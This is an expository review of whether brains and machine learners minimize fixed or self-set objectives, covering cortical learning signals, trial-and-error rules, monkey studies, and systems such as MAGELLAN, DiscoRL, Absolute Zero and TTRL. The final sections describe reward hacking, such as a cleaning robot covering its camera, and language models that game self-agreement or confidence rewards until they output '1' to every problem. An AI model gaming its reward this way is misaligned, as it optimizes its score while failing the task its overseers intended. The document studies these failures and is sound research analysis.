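The signals also differed from those in standard backpropagation because they reflected whether the error was rising or falling, rather than the error itself. If the pattern stayed 60 degrees from its target, a signal based on the change in error would be zero, while backpropagation would still produce a strong correction.

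To test whether learning depends on these signals, the researchers used light to activate neurons in the outermost layer of the cortex that inhibit the apical dendrites. The tailored signals disappeared and learning was poor. But the apical dendrites may do other things that learning requires, and suppressing them would disrupt those too. Scheib, Newman and colleagues, in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, found that dendrites and cell bodies carry different information about cues, actions and corrections. A difference between the two could therefore help control behaviour as well as, or instead of, guiding learning.

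Harnett, whose laboratory ran the striped-pattern experiment, calls it the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals. But the 2025 preprint leaves open how much the signals change synapses and how much they help neurons compute from moment to moment. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

We can also compare the neurons' activity with what a loss would predict. Let p be the average activity of the plus neurons, m that of the minus neurons, and T the difference needed to reach the target. A natural loss is

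L = ½(T − (p − m))²

When there is a shortfall, e = T − (p − m), steepest descent raises p and lowers m by equal amounts. Over days of practice, however, the plus neurons stayed about as active while the minus neurons became quieter. Adding a penalty on activity, c(p + m), to the loss can explain this. The change in p is then proportional to e − c, and the change in m to −e − c. If c equals e, p stays the same and m falls, as observed.

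Francioni and colleagues suggest that the mice found an energy-saving solution, but a penalty on activity chosen to fit the result can't also count as a successful prediction of it. The other neurons in view, which had no effect on the pattern, don't show which version of the loss is right. Among neurons that started out equally active, their activity changed by an amount between the changes in the plus and minus neurons, which both versions predict. A better test, if it could be done, would increase the penalty on activity and check whether the plus neurons also become quieter.

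### Learning by trial and error

A brain could also reduce a loss using only a signal broadcast to its synapses. Suppose each synapse varies slightly at random, and the signal conveys how much the loss rose or fell. Each synapse then makes a lasting change proportional to the change in the loss, in the direction of its own random variation if the loss fell and in the opposite direction if it rose.

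Here is how this works for the two synapses from before whose gradient was (−3, 1). Variations of a and b change the loss by −3a + b, so there are four equally likely cases:

| Random variation | Change in loss | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, +0.1) | −0.2 | (+0.02, +0.02) |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | −0.4 | (+0.04, −0.04) |
| (−0.1, +0.1) | +0.4 | (+0.04, −0.04) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | +0.2 | (+0.02, +0.02) |

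The average lasting change is (0.03, −0.01), which is exactly in the direction of steepest descent, (3, −1), even though nothing in the system calculates a gradient. The second synapse still changes in the wrong direction half the time. A researcher might therefore wrongly conclude from one update that the synapses ignore the loss, or from the average of many updates that the brain uses backpropagation.

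The weakness of trial and error is that it becomes very noisy in large networks. Raman and O’Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, consider a rule that varies all N synapses at once and then keeps or reverses the whole variation. The alignment between such an update and the steepest way down, where 1 is perfect, averages about

√(2/(πN))

This value is 0.08 with 100 synapses and 0.008 with 10,000. The rest of the update is essentially random, and random changes tend to worsen performance in a partly trained network.

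More specific feedback improves the alignment. Raman and O'Leary give the example of a tennis coach, who could mark each serve out of 10 or give feedback on separate aspects of it, such as how hard the player hits the ball. Suppose 10,000 synapses are divided into four equal groups, and each group controls an independent part of the serve and receives its own mark. The alignment within each group is 0.016, twice as high as with a single mark for the whole serve. Much of this advantage disappears if the parts affect one another.

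Some animals seem to have several feedback channels. In fruit flies, a learning centre called the mushroom body has about 15 compartments, which different dopamine neurons connect to. Flies need a different subset of these neurons to associate a smell with fructose than to associate it with the amino acid aspartic acid, although both rewards teach them to approach the smell. Francioni's results in mice suggest that feedback in the mammalian cortex can also differ between neurons. This is evidence against a single broadcast being the only teaching signal there, but the cortex could still learn by trial and error with separate feedback for different neurons.

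Researchers proposed that zebra finches learn their songs by trial and error, randomly varying the activity of certain neurons and reinforcing variations that improve the song. According to Raman and O'Leary, this theory predicted specific features of the birds' neural wiring, which later studies confirmed. This supports the theory more than a good fit to old data would, but wiring that permits a learning rule doesn't prove that the birds use it.

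Making many small updates for each example also reduces the noise. Christensen and Kallsen (2024), in *Is Learning in Biological Neural Networks based on Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, analysed a model in which each synapse changes according to the random timing of spikes and a shared signal about the loss. They proved that with enough updates per example, the model closely follows the path of gradient descent. The typical gap is at most a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of connections and n is the number of updates per example. A network with 100 times as many connections therefore needs 100 times as many updates per example to keep the same guarantee.

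Christensen and Kallsen think many updates are plausible because neurons produce many spikes, even when an animal is resting. But their theorem is about a simplified model in which the network gets feedback on the same example after every small change. A real animal often gets feedback only once, after a delay. A mouse that reaches for food and misses doesn't find out how slightly different reaches would have gone.

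In *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025) argue that trial and error describes biological learning better than backpropagation does, and that the brain uses its own noise to learn. They accept that such methods usually need more trials, but report that modern versions can compete with backpropagation in artificial networks. One could test their view by making the relevant neurons less variable. This should slow learning if it depends on random variation, but leave it about the same or improve it if the brain computes gradients directly.

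### Training monkeys and networks on the same objects

Researchers can't yet follow all the synapses between a monkey's eye and its hand, but they can test whether a population of neurons changes as a loss would predict. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) trained three macaques to recognize eight objects, such as a bear, a chair and a plane, against random backgrounds. A monkey saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose the matching object from two pictures. During training, performance rose from 0.50 to 2.82 on a scale where zero means guessing.

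The researchers then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognizing objects, while the trained monkeys and three untrained ones simply looked at images. Median selectivity for particular objects was 63% higher in the trained monkeys, and a measure of how similar the activity was across different views of the same object was 41% higher. A simple decoder that identified the objects from neural activity scored 3.31 with the trained monkeys and 2.70 with the untrained ones.

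IT had changed, but much less than the monkeys' behaviour. Even in the untrained monkeys, IT contained enough information to identify the objects as accurately as the trained monkeys did. Training seems to have made this information easier to extract, while most of the learning happened in areas that use IT's output.

To test whether a loss could have predicted changes of this size, Sörensen and colleagues took 11 artificial networks already trained on large collections of images. In each network, they identified the layer that best matched IT in the untrained monkeys. They then used gradient descent with a range of settings to train versions of these networks on the monkeys' 800 training images. Of the 660 resulting networks, 208 performed about as well as the trained monkeys.

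The researchers compared the changes in these 208 networks with the differences between the two groups of monkeys:

| Measure | Networks that matched |
|---|---|
| Selectivity for objects | 80% |
| Similarity between views of one object | 61% |
| Accuracy of the decoder | 36% |
| All three | 28% (59 networks) |

The researchers had chosen these 59 networks for matching the data, so they also tested the networks against results they hadn't used in the selection. The monkeys were rewarded only for identifying objects, but IT in the trained monkeys also contained 50% more information about an object's size and about 21% more about its horizontal and vertical position. There was no significant difference for rotation. The 59 networks predicted the gains in information about size and position better than the other networks did, and correctly showed little change for rotation.

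This is good evidence that IT changes in ways that suit the task, but much weaker evidence that it does so by gradient descent. The study compared three training methods, including one that imitated the monkeys' choices between two pictures, and all three used gradients. If networks trained by trial and error matched the monkeys just as often, the match would be no reason to prefer gradient descent. Of the networks that performed as well as the monkeys, 149 failed at least one of the three comparisons, so gradient descent and the right level of performance aren't enough to predict how IT will change.

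Sörensen and colleagues use gradient descent to work out how a system should change to do a task well, and accept that it may not resemble the brain's mechanism. They also note that the brain may be unable to make some of the changes that gradient descent would.

The comparison between monkeys is also limited because the researchers didn't record from the same animals before and after training, so some of the differences might have existed from the start. Their statistical tests suggest that ordinary variation between individuals doesn't explain the results, but the evidence was fairly weak for the similarity measure (p = 0.041). To test for a general improvement in vision, they compared only one trained monkey with one untrained monkey. IT in the trained monkey didn't contain significantly more information about new objects.

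The study also measured only the end of learning. A network trained by trial and error might reach a similar end state by a much less direct route, so recordings during training would better distinguish the theories.

### Changes that the loss doesn't ask for

Brain-computer interfaces let researchers follow a population of neurons throughout learning. In *How learning unfolds in the brain* (2021), Jay Hennig and colleagues reviewed what such experiments imply for the idea that brains optimize an objective. They found that artificial networks trained on a task reproduce many peculiar features of neural activity. But they also identified features of learning that optimization doesn't readily explain. The structure of neurons' variability is surprisingly inflexible, animals use several learning processes even in simple tasks, and neural activity changes a lot in ways unrelated to the task.

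The striped pattern in the mouse experiment shows why the unrelated changes are a problem. The pattern depends only on p − m, so raising both groups' activity by 5 units leaves the error the same. Because the gradient of the error is zero in that direction, gradient descent would never cause such a change. If one occurs, something else must be responsible, perhaps the animal becoming more alert or losing interest. Hennig and colleagues think an account of biological learning has to explain these features, but they don't reject optimization because of them.

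A learner might also have a good reason to depart from the gradient, because following it can undo earlier learning. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights (1, 0) and has learned to output 1 when only the first input is on. It now has to learn to output 0 when both are on, where it currently outputs 1. Steepest descent reduces both weights equally, to (0.5, −0.5). This solves the new task, but the neuron now outputs 0.5 instead of 1 on the old one.

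Now suppose the neuron can change only the second weight, leaving the first alone because the old task depends on it. The weights become (1, −1), which solves both tasks. This update points 45 degrees away from steepest descent on the new task's loss. Adding the old task's loss wouldn't change the initial gradient, because the old task is already solved and its gradient is zero there. Gradient descent on both losses together would also eventually reach (1, −1), but performance on the old task would get worse for a while first.

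A network with many outputs has another way to protect old learning. We can often describe a change to its weights with two lists of numbers: v, for how much each input is involved, and u, for how much each output neuron is involved. The weight from input j to neuron i then changes by uᵢvⱼ. For two such changes, the overlap is

(u₁ · u₂) × (v₁ · v₂)

which is zero if either part is zero. So the network can avoid interference by changing how its neurons weigh different inputs, or by changing different neurons. If two tasks should share what they learn, it can increase the overlap instead.

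Real neurons might control these two things separately, since a neuron can become more excitable overall or more sensitive to some inputs than to others. This is still a theory, though simulations show that it can work. To test it in an animal, researchers could teach two tasks in sequence and measure which synapses change during the second. Gradient descent on the second task predicts changes wherever they would help with that task. The theory predicts fewer changes at synapses that the first task relies on, even if changing them would speed up learning of the second.

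### Inferring a loss from behaviour

Synapses are hard to measure, but inferring a loss from what people do is also difficult, because the best choice is often the same for many losses. If someone's throws scatter evenly to the left and right of where she aims, she should aim at the centre of the target whether she is minimizing the distance from the centre or its square, so we can't tell from her aim which one she is minimizing.

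In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (2004), Konrad Kording and Daniel Wolpert avoided this problem by making the errors lopsided. Suppose three throws in four land exactly where a person aims, and the fourth lands 4 centimetres to the right. If she aims at the centre, her average squared error is ¼ × 16 = 4. If she aims 1 centimetre to the left, it falls to its minimum, ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 3, but her average distance from the centre rises from 1 to 1.5 centimetres. Someone who minimizes squared error should therefore aim to the left, and someone who minimizes distance should aim at the centre.

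Kording and Wolpert controlled how lopsided people's errors were in a pointing task, and inferred the loss from how their average position shifted. The loss grew roughly with the square of the error for small errors but more slowly for large ones, so an occasional bad miss influenced people less than a squared loss would predict. This is much better evidence for a particular loss than people generally getting closer to a target with practice, because the rival losses predicted different behaviour.

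Even so, behaviour depends on what a person believes as well as on what she is trying to minimize. Suppose the thrower aims half a centimetre to the left. Two explanations fit equally well:

- she minimizes the squared error, but believes that one throw in eight goes astray
- she knows that one throw in four goes astray, but minimizes the error raised to the power of 1.56

Long practice makes the second explanation more likely, since she has had time to learn how often her throws miss. Researchers could also ask her how often she misses, but the estimate she reports might not be the one that guides her arm.

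## How far do today's machine learners set their own objectives?

Researchers have to infer what a person is trying to minimize, but they can read a machine's program to see which parts of its objective it can change and which stay fixed however long it trains. Some systems can only choose which goal to work on next. Others can change their training problems, the labels that count as correct answers, or the loss itself. All of these systems still depend on something that people supply.

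### Goals in a prompt

Typing "plan a week of vegetarian dinners" gives a language model a goal and immediately changes its behaviour. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the standard description of an agent built from a language model. The agent's policy picks each action based on the history so far and the goal, g. A separate reward function, R(τ, g), equals 1 if the whole sequence of actions, τ, achieves g and 0 if it doesn't.

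During training, an agent's goal is an input that also determines which actions earn a reward, and therefore how the weights change. When people use the trained agent, the goal is only an input and does not change the weights.

This makes "fixed loss" less simple than it sounds. Take the one-weight learner again, but replace its target of 2 with g:

L = ½(w − g)²

The formula for the loss L is the same whatever g is, so a programmer can correctly call the loss fixed, even though changing g changes the value that training moves the weight w toward. A learner that picks g affects its own training without editing the loss. But if it picked g to make L small, it would choose g = w and learn nothing, so it needs some other way to choose g.

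Agents can also choose goals without further training. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language model agent that sets its own next task, but only within the limits of its program and its system prompt, the standing instructions it starts with. Those instructions can be as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". Such an agent could set itself tasks for weeks while its weights stay the same. If somebody later trained the model on records of those weeks, the goals it had chosen would affect its weights.

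### Choosing what to practise

Other agents learn from the goals they choose. Colas, Karch and colleagues call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", in their 2020 survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They define a goal as a compact description, such as the coordinates of a target, together with a function that measures whether the agent has reached it.

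Suppose a robot is learning to push a cup along a table. One round of the survey's training loop goes like this:

1. The robot observes the table and picks a goal, such as moving the cup to the 30 cm mark.
2. It pushes the cup, which stops at 18 cm, and it stores a record of the attempt.
3. It relabels a copy of the record, as if the goal had been 18 cm all along.
4. It calculates its own rewards, giving 1 if the cup is within 2 cm of the goal and 0 otherwise. The original record gets 0 and the relabelled one gets 1.
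5. It uses these rewards to update its policy. It may also update how it describes goals, how it scores them and how it picks the next one.

Relabelling lets the robot learn from failure, since a bad attempt at reaching 30 cm is a perfect attempt at reaching 18 cm.

Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals "autotelic", so an agent needs to do very little to qualify. In the simplest autotelic agents, engineers list the possible goals, decide how to describe them and define the test for success, and the agent only picks from the list.

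Whether we say a machine sets its own goals also depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent, even if the program stays the same. The algorithm Agent57 starts each round of training by choosing how much weight to give intrinsic and outside rewards. Its designers never described this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that if we count the mechanism that makes the choice as part of the agent, Agent57 sets its own goals.

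Choosing goals independently can also be a disadvantage. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents on a fixed set of goals, some of which needed both agents. If two agents choose independently among ten equally likely goals, they choose the same one only a tenth of the time. Pairs that chose this way failed to master the full range of goals. Pairs did as well as centrally coordinated ones once one agent could send the other a message before each round and both had learned what the messages meant. People can coordinate more easily because they can agree in words on what to do.

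### A language model that tracks its progress

The main problem for an agent with thousands of possible goals is deciding which are worth practising. It could choose by learning progress, as some people seem to, but it can't keep testing itself on every goal. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict its own success rate from the wording of a goal. The system compares its current prediction with that of an older copy of the predictor:

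progress = |predicted success now − predicted success before|

If the predicted chance of success at growing a lion has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, progress on that goal is 0.2, while progress on picking up a chair is zero if its prediction has stayed at 0.95. The share of goals the agent chooses at random falls from 100% to 20%, and it chooses the rest in proportion to their progress. Because the predictor works from language, practice on one animal also changes the predictions for similar animals.

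The agent practised in a text-based simulated world, where growing a carnivore requires a herbivore, which requires a plant, which requires water. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because something was missing from the scene, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. An agent that picked every goal equally often would therefore spend most of its time on impossible ones.

Gaven and colleagues ran each method eight times, for 500,000 attempts per run. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached 90% success in every category. It beat an agent that chose goals evenly and one that tracked progress on each goal separately. But an agent that tracked progress on expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. The experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, so the agent could dismiss 20,000 of them together.

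The predictor also worked for goals the agent had never practised. Its predictions differed from the actual success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate tracking. It was much less accurate for carnivores, with an error of 0.30.

Gaven and colleagues used a small language model (248 million weights) and advise against generalizing their findings to open-ended learning in the real world. The agent chose when to practice each goal, but it couldn't add goals to the list, change the test for success, or choose goals by anything other than progress.

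Later systems give language models more of the work. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model breaks goals into steps for a smaller network to carry out. Once the agent masters a goal, the smaller network learns to perform it as a single skill, which the language model can use for harder goals. The goals come from a fixed set supplied from outside, which the paper lists as a limitation. In *SCALAR* (2026), a language model specifies the skills, including what must be true before and after each one. Making a table might require wood beforehand and a table afterwards, and the second condition can serve as a test for success. This is closer to inventing a goal, although the skills serve a larger task.

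### Learning the loss itself

An agent can learn a new way of learning while keeping the same goals. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues noted that researchers had discovered the update rules of reinforcement learning by hand over many years, and asked whether a machine could discover alternatives from data. The usual approach has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns by reducing a loss. In the outer loop, a program measures how well the trained agent performs and adjusts the loss so that the next agent does better.

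The one-weight learner can show how this works. Suppose each learner starts at w = 0 and takes a single step of size 0.5 on the loss ½(w − θ)², where θ is a number the outer loop can change. The step takes it to 0.5θ. The outer loop scores the result by its distance from the right answer, which is still 2:

outer loss = ½(0.5θ − 2)²

If θ starts at 1, the learner ends at 0.5 and the outer loss is 1.125. The slope of the outer loss with respect to θ is 0.5 × (0.5 − 2) = −0.75, so an outer step of size 1 raises θ to 1.75. The next learner starts from zero and reaches 0.875, with an outer loss of about 0.63. Eventually θ settles at 4, and each learner ends at 2.

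So the best loss for this learner has its minimum in the wrong place, at 4, because the learner only gets halfway there. Similarly, in the optimal reward problem, the best reward for a limited animal can differ from its fitness. A learned loss can also fail in new conditions, since a learner with a hundred steps would go all the way to 4.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a much larger version. A neural network called the meta-network replaces θ. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent reduces. The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. The agents also make some predictions with no assigned meaning, which the meta-network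 can learn to use. Some of these predictions came to carry information about upcoming large rewards, or about how varied the agent's own actions would be.

The first rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. The team tested it on two other collections of environments, then added those to the training set to produce Disco103. Both rules were then tested on three more games, including the puzzle game Sokoban. The learned rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones on a number of benchmarks, and they improved as the team added more varied environments. The rules also worked for agents with more weights and more data than those used to discover them, so they avoided the problem of the learner that overshoots to 4, at least within the range tested.

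These agents didn't choose their own objectives. The environments supplied the rewards, and the outer loop scored every version of the loss by the agents' performance. No single agent could change the loss, because they all shared one meta-network. The closest comparison in nature is evolution shaping how animals learn.

The method used in the outer loop matters too, but researchers know little about which works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between such methods and examines how the choice affects, among other things, whether a learned algorithm generalizes to new settings.

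### Problems that a model sets itself

Language models increasingly learn by reinforcement on problems whose answers a program can check. People usually write or collect these problems, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both proposed and solved the problems.

Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. Python runs the proposed program, rejects it if it fails, and otherwise supplies the correct answer. As the solver, the model gets 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one.

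As proposer, it earns more for harder problems, as long as they are solvable. The model attempts each problem several times, and if r is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

- 0 if r is 0 or 1
- 1 − r otherwise

The reward for a problem that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts is 0.75. After some practice, the model might solve it in 7 of 8, and the reward falls to 0.125. Once the model always solves it, the reward is zero and the problem no longer attracts the learner, like one of Gershman's "played out" goals.

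Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as a measure of how much the model is expected to improve, but the formula measures difficulty. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess which of four outputs will appear. The model succeeds a quarter of the time, so the proposer can keep earning 0.75 without the model improving. The system runs each program twice to exclude those with random outputs, but a scrambling program passes this check if it always gives the same output for the same input.

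The training raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight model that specialized in code from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, even though all the practice problems were about code. The final average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

That comparison mixes models with different starting points. Comparing only models with the same start gives a less impressive picture:

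| Starting model | Before training | After Absolute Zero | Best rival trained on people's problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero does clearly better in one case and slightly worse in two. The systems it was compared with also differed in how many problems they used and in whether those were about code or mathematics, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-set problems.

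In a more informative control experiment, Zhao and colleagues left out the proposer's training, so the model wrote problems when prompted but never learned to write better ones. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, this version scored 45.4, and the full system scored 46.8. About four fifths of the improvement remained without any reward for choosing good problems. Removing the examples of past problems from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, by 3 points, perhaps because the new problems became less varied.

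Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried a different reward for the proposer, one that peaks when the model solves a problem half the time. It lowered accuracy by 2%. They also tested whether the training taught models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts and the original ones did better with many, although the second difference wasn't statistically significant.

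This pattern suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but it has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100. If training raises its success rate to one in three, its single-attempt score improves a lot, even though it could already solve the problem. Chae and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 7 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

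### Rewards from a model's own answers

Absolute Zero depends on Python to check answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes this outside check and uses problems written by people. Its model answers each problem 64 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and all others get 0.

A 7-billion-weight model specialized in mathematics improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. Its average across four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Some other models gained less. Llama3.1-8B improved by 8.2 points on average, and a Mistral model fell from 0.8 to zero on AIME.

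These models practised on the same problems they were later tested on, though without seeing the answers. Practice on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, so the gains weren't simply memorization. As a control, Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test problems with the true answers. They treat the resulting scores as the upper limit for their method, which came close to it.

What the model is maximizing here turns out to be simple. Suppose it answers "12" half the time, "15" 30% of the time and something else otherwise. With many attempts, its average reward is 0.5, the share of its most common answer. Training therefore increases

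the largest share that any one answer receives

and this reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong. The truth appears nowhere in the objective. In Gershman's terms the objective is endogenous, because its value depends entirely on the state of the model. It helps only when the most common answer is usually correct.

The trained model did better than a majority vote of the original, even though that vote supplied the first labels. Zuo and colleagues explain that the labels improve as the model does. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on a problem where the majority answer is right can change the majority answer on another where it was wrong.

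Intuitor, another method from 2025, uses the model's confidence as the reward. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The reward is higher when these probabilities are further from an even spread. Intuitor doesn't require answers to match, so it can also apply to tasks like writing an essay, where a majority vote makes little sense. But a model can be confident in a wrong answer, just as the majority answer can be wrong.

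Most of the work that followed TTRL in 2026 tries to make the labels more trustworthy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses popular wrong answers, which earn rewards and so become more popular with each round. It checks answers with an outside tool before counting them, which brings back some of the outside supervision that TTRL had removed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards information, since the winning answer becomes the same label whether it receives 33 or 60 of 64 votes.

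*TTVS* (2026) keeps the majority vote as its reward. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable. Without one, it is hard to know in advance whether to trust a model's majority vote on a new kind of problem.

### When the written objective isn't what the machine follows

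In Absolute Zero, even the written objective is a poor guide to what the training does. The objective adds the proposer's reward to the solver's. Suppose the two count equally, and ignore the penalties. For a problem that the model solves a share r of the time, the total is

(1 − r) + r = 1

The sum is the same for every success rate between 0 and 1. If training really maximized the sum, it would not push the model to get better at the problem, because the proposer would lose whatever reward the solver gained.

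The model improves anyway because each update makes well-rewarded proposals more likely, treating the proposer's reward as a given number, and separately makes correct answers more likely. The update never makes answers worse to raise the reward for proposing, although doing so would increase the first term of the sum. It therefore leaves out part of the gradient of the sum as written.

As in the two-weight learner with conflicting objectives, each part improves its own score, and a single loss describes the whole poorly. So whether the loss is fixed can depend on whether "loss" means the formula in the paper, the target at a given moment, or a function that the weights actually descend.

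### How close is this to what people do?

The systems differ both in what the machine can change and in what people have fixed:

| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | Its current task | The weights and the standing instructions |
| MAGELLAN | Which goals it practises | The list of goals, the success test and the use of progress |
| DiscoRL (Disco57 and Disco103) | The loss | The environments' rewards and the outer score |
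| Absolute Zero | The training problems | Python, the types of problem and the reward formulas |
| TTRL | The labels | The problems and the voting rule |

Absolute Zero comes closest to inventing a goal. The model writes its own problems, tries to solve them, and earns less reward for proposing them once they become easy. But it can't decide what counts as success. The adults who made up games in a virtual bedroom also decided how to score them. To do the same, Absolute Zero would have to write its own checker as well as its own problems.

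A prompted agent is closer to a person in a different way, because it can state an arbitrary goal in words, pursue it and move on, as someone might decide to visit every pub in a county. Unlike the agent, people also learn from the goals they adopt. McDougle's volunteers could learn from a goal image they had just seen for the first time. MAGELLAN learns from the goals it selects, but it needs hundreds of thousands of attempts and a list of goals to select from.

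None of these systems can replace its highest-level rule, such as MAGELLAN's preference for progress. People may also have fixed rules beneath their changing goals, so this is not a clear difference between them and machines. They differ more clearly in the range of goals they can take up, since a person can choose window cleaning, chess or kindness, while Absolute Zero is limited to Python problems.

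### Do self-set objectives work better than fixed ones?

So far there is no good evidence that learners do better by setting their own objectives than by following a well-designed fixed one with the same amount of computation. MAGELLAN beat learners that had no useful guidance but lost to one with good groups of goals. TTRL approached the results of training with correct answers, but Zuo and colleagues regard those results as a ceiling. Absolute Zero has had mixed results against models trained on problems supplied by people. DiscoRL beat expert-designed learning rules, but both were used to maximise the same game scores, so its success supports learned losses over handwritten ones and is little evidence for self-set goals.

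Self-set objectives look more useful where no good fixed objective is available. Experts can sort 25,000 goals in a small artificial zoo, but they couldn't sort everything a household robot might try. True answers are also unavailable for unsolved problems. In such cases the realistic alternative is a poor fixed objective, and MAGELLAN's advantage over choosing goals evenly shows that the gain can be large.

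It is hard to give each method equal computation. MAGELLAN and the methods it was compared with made the same number of attempts, but MAGELLAN also had to train a second version of its language model to predict progress. For DiscoRL, a fair comparison would include the computation used to train hundreds of agents to find the rule, perhaps divided among all the agents that later use it. In Absolute Zero, half of each training batch goes to proposing problems, and the model has to attempt each proposal several times to score it. A model given ready-made problems could use all of that computation to solve them, though someone would have had to write the problems first.

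## What goes wrong when a learner can change its own objective?

An agent that could write its own reward function could give every situation a reward of 1. If it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9, every situation is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so no action is better than any other and the agent has nothing left to learn. Gershman calls this "perpetual bliss". He presumes that poor fitness ends it quickly in nature, since an animal that enjoys falling off cliffs won't survive long. A machine has no such protection unless somebody builds it in.

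Reward hacking, in which a learner exploits a flaw in a reward that someone else wrote, is a different problem. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt might cover the camera. The engineer can compare this with what she wanted and fix the reward. An agent in perpetual bliss has succeeded completely by its own standard, which gives it no reason to change.

Language models that learn from their own agreement or confidence fall between learners with a fixed objective and learners that can change it. An engineer writes the reward rule, but the model can increase its reward by giving more uniform answers, without solving more problems.

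### Rising agreement, falling accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and earned a reward for answers that matched the majority. At first, its accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as when the reward was based on the true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice its starting level, and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer "1".

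The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, because a model that answers "1" to every problem always agrees with itself. The learning rule compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem. Once all 32 answers earn the full reward of 1, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing more from agreement.

A model can start giving wrong answers while it can still find the right ones. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model trained by majority vote that correctly works out 109 + 33 = 142 and then gives 0 as its final answer.

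Rewarding confidence can be even worse. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that two models grew more confident while their accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems fell to zero. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only one of its models, a specialist in mathematics, stayed stable through long training on majority votes, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence instead.

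Better settings seem to delay the collapse without preventing it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tuned five rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. One reward, the probability of the whole response, favours short responses. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a two-word response scores 0.81 and a twenty-word response scores 0.12. Rewards for low average uncertainty led the model to repeat itself.

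### Why every problem gets the same answer

Part of the collapse follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model's most common answer to a problem is "12", which it gives 40% of the time, or at odds of 2 to 3. In the analysis by He and colleagues, fully optimizing each round's reward multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is 3, the odds become 2 to 1, 6 to 1 and 18 to 1 over three rounds, and the share of "12" rises from 40% to 67%, 86% and 95%. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but in the same direction.

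This explains why a model settles on its most likely answer to each problem, but not why it gives the same answer to all of them. The number of problems seems to matter. When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more.

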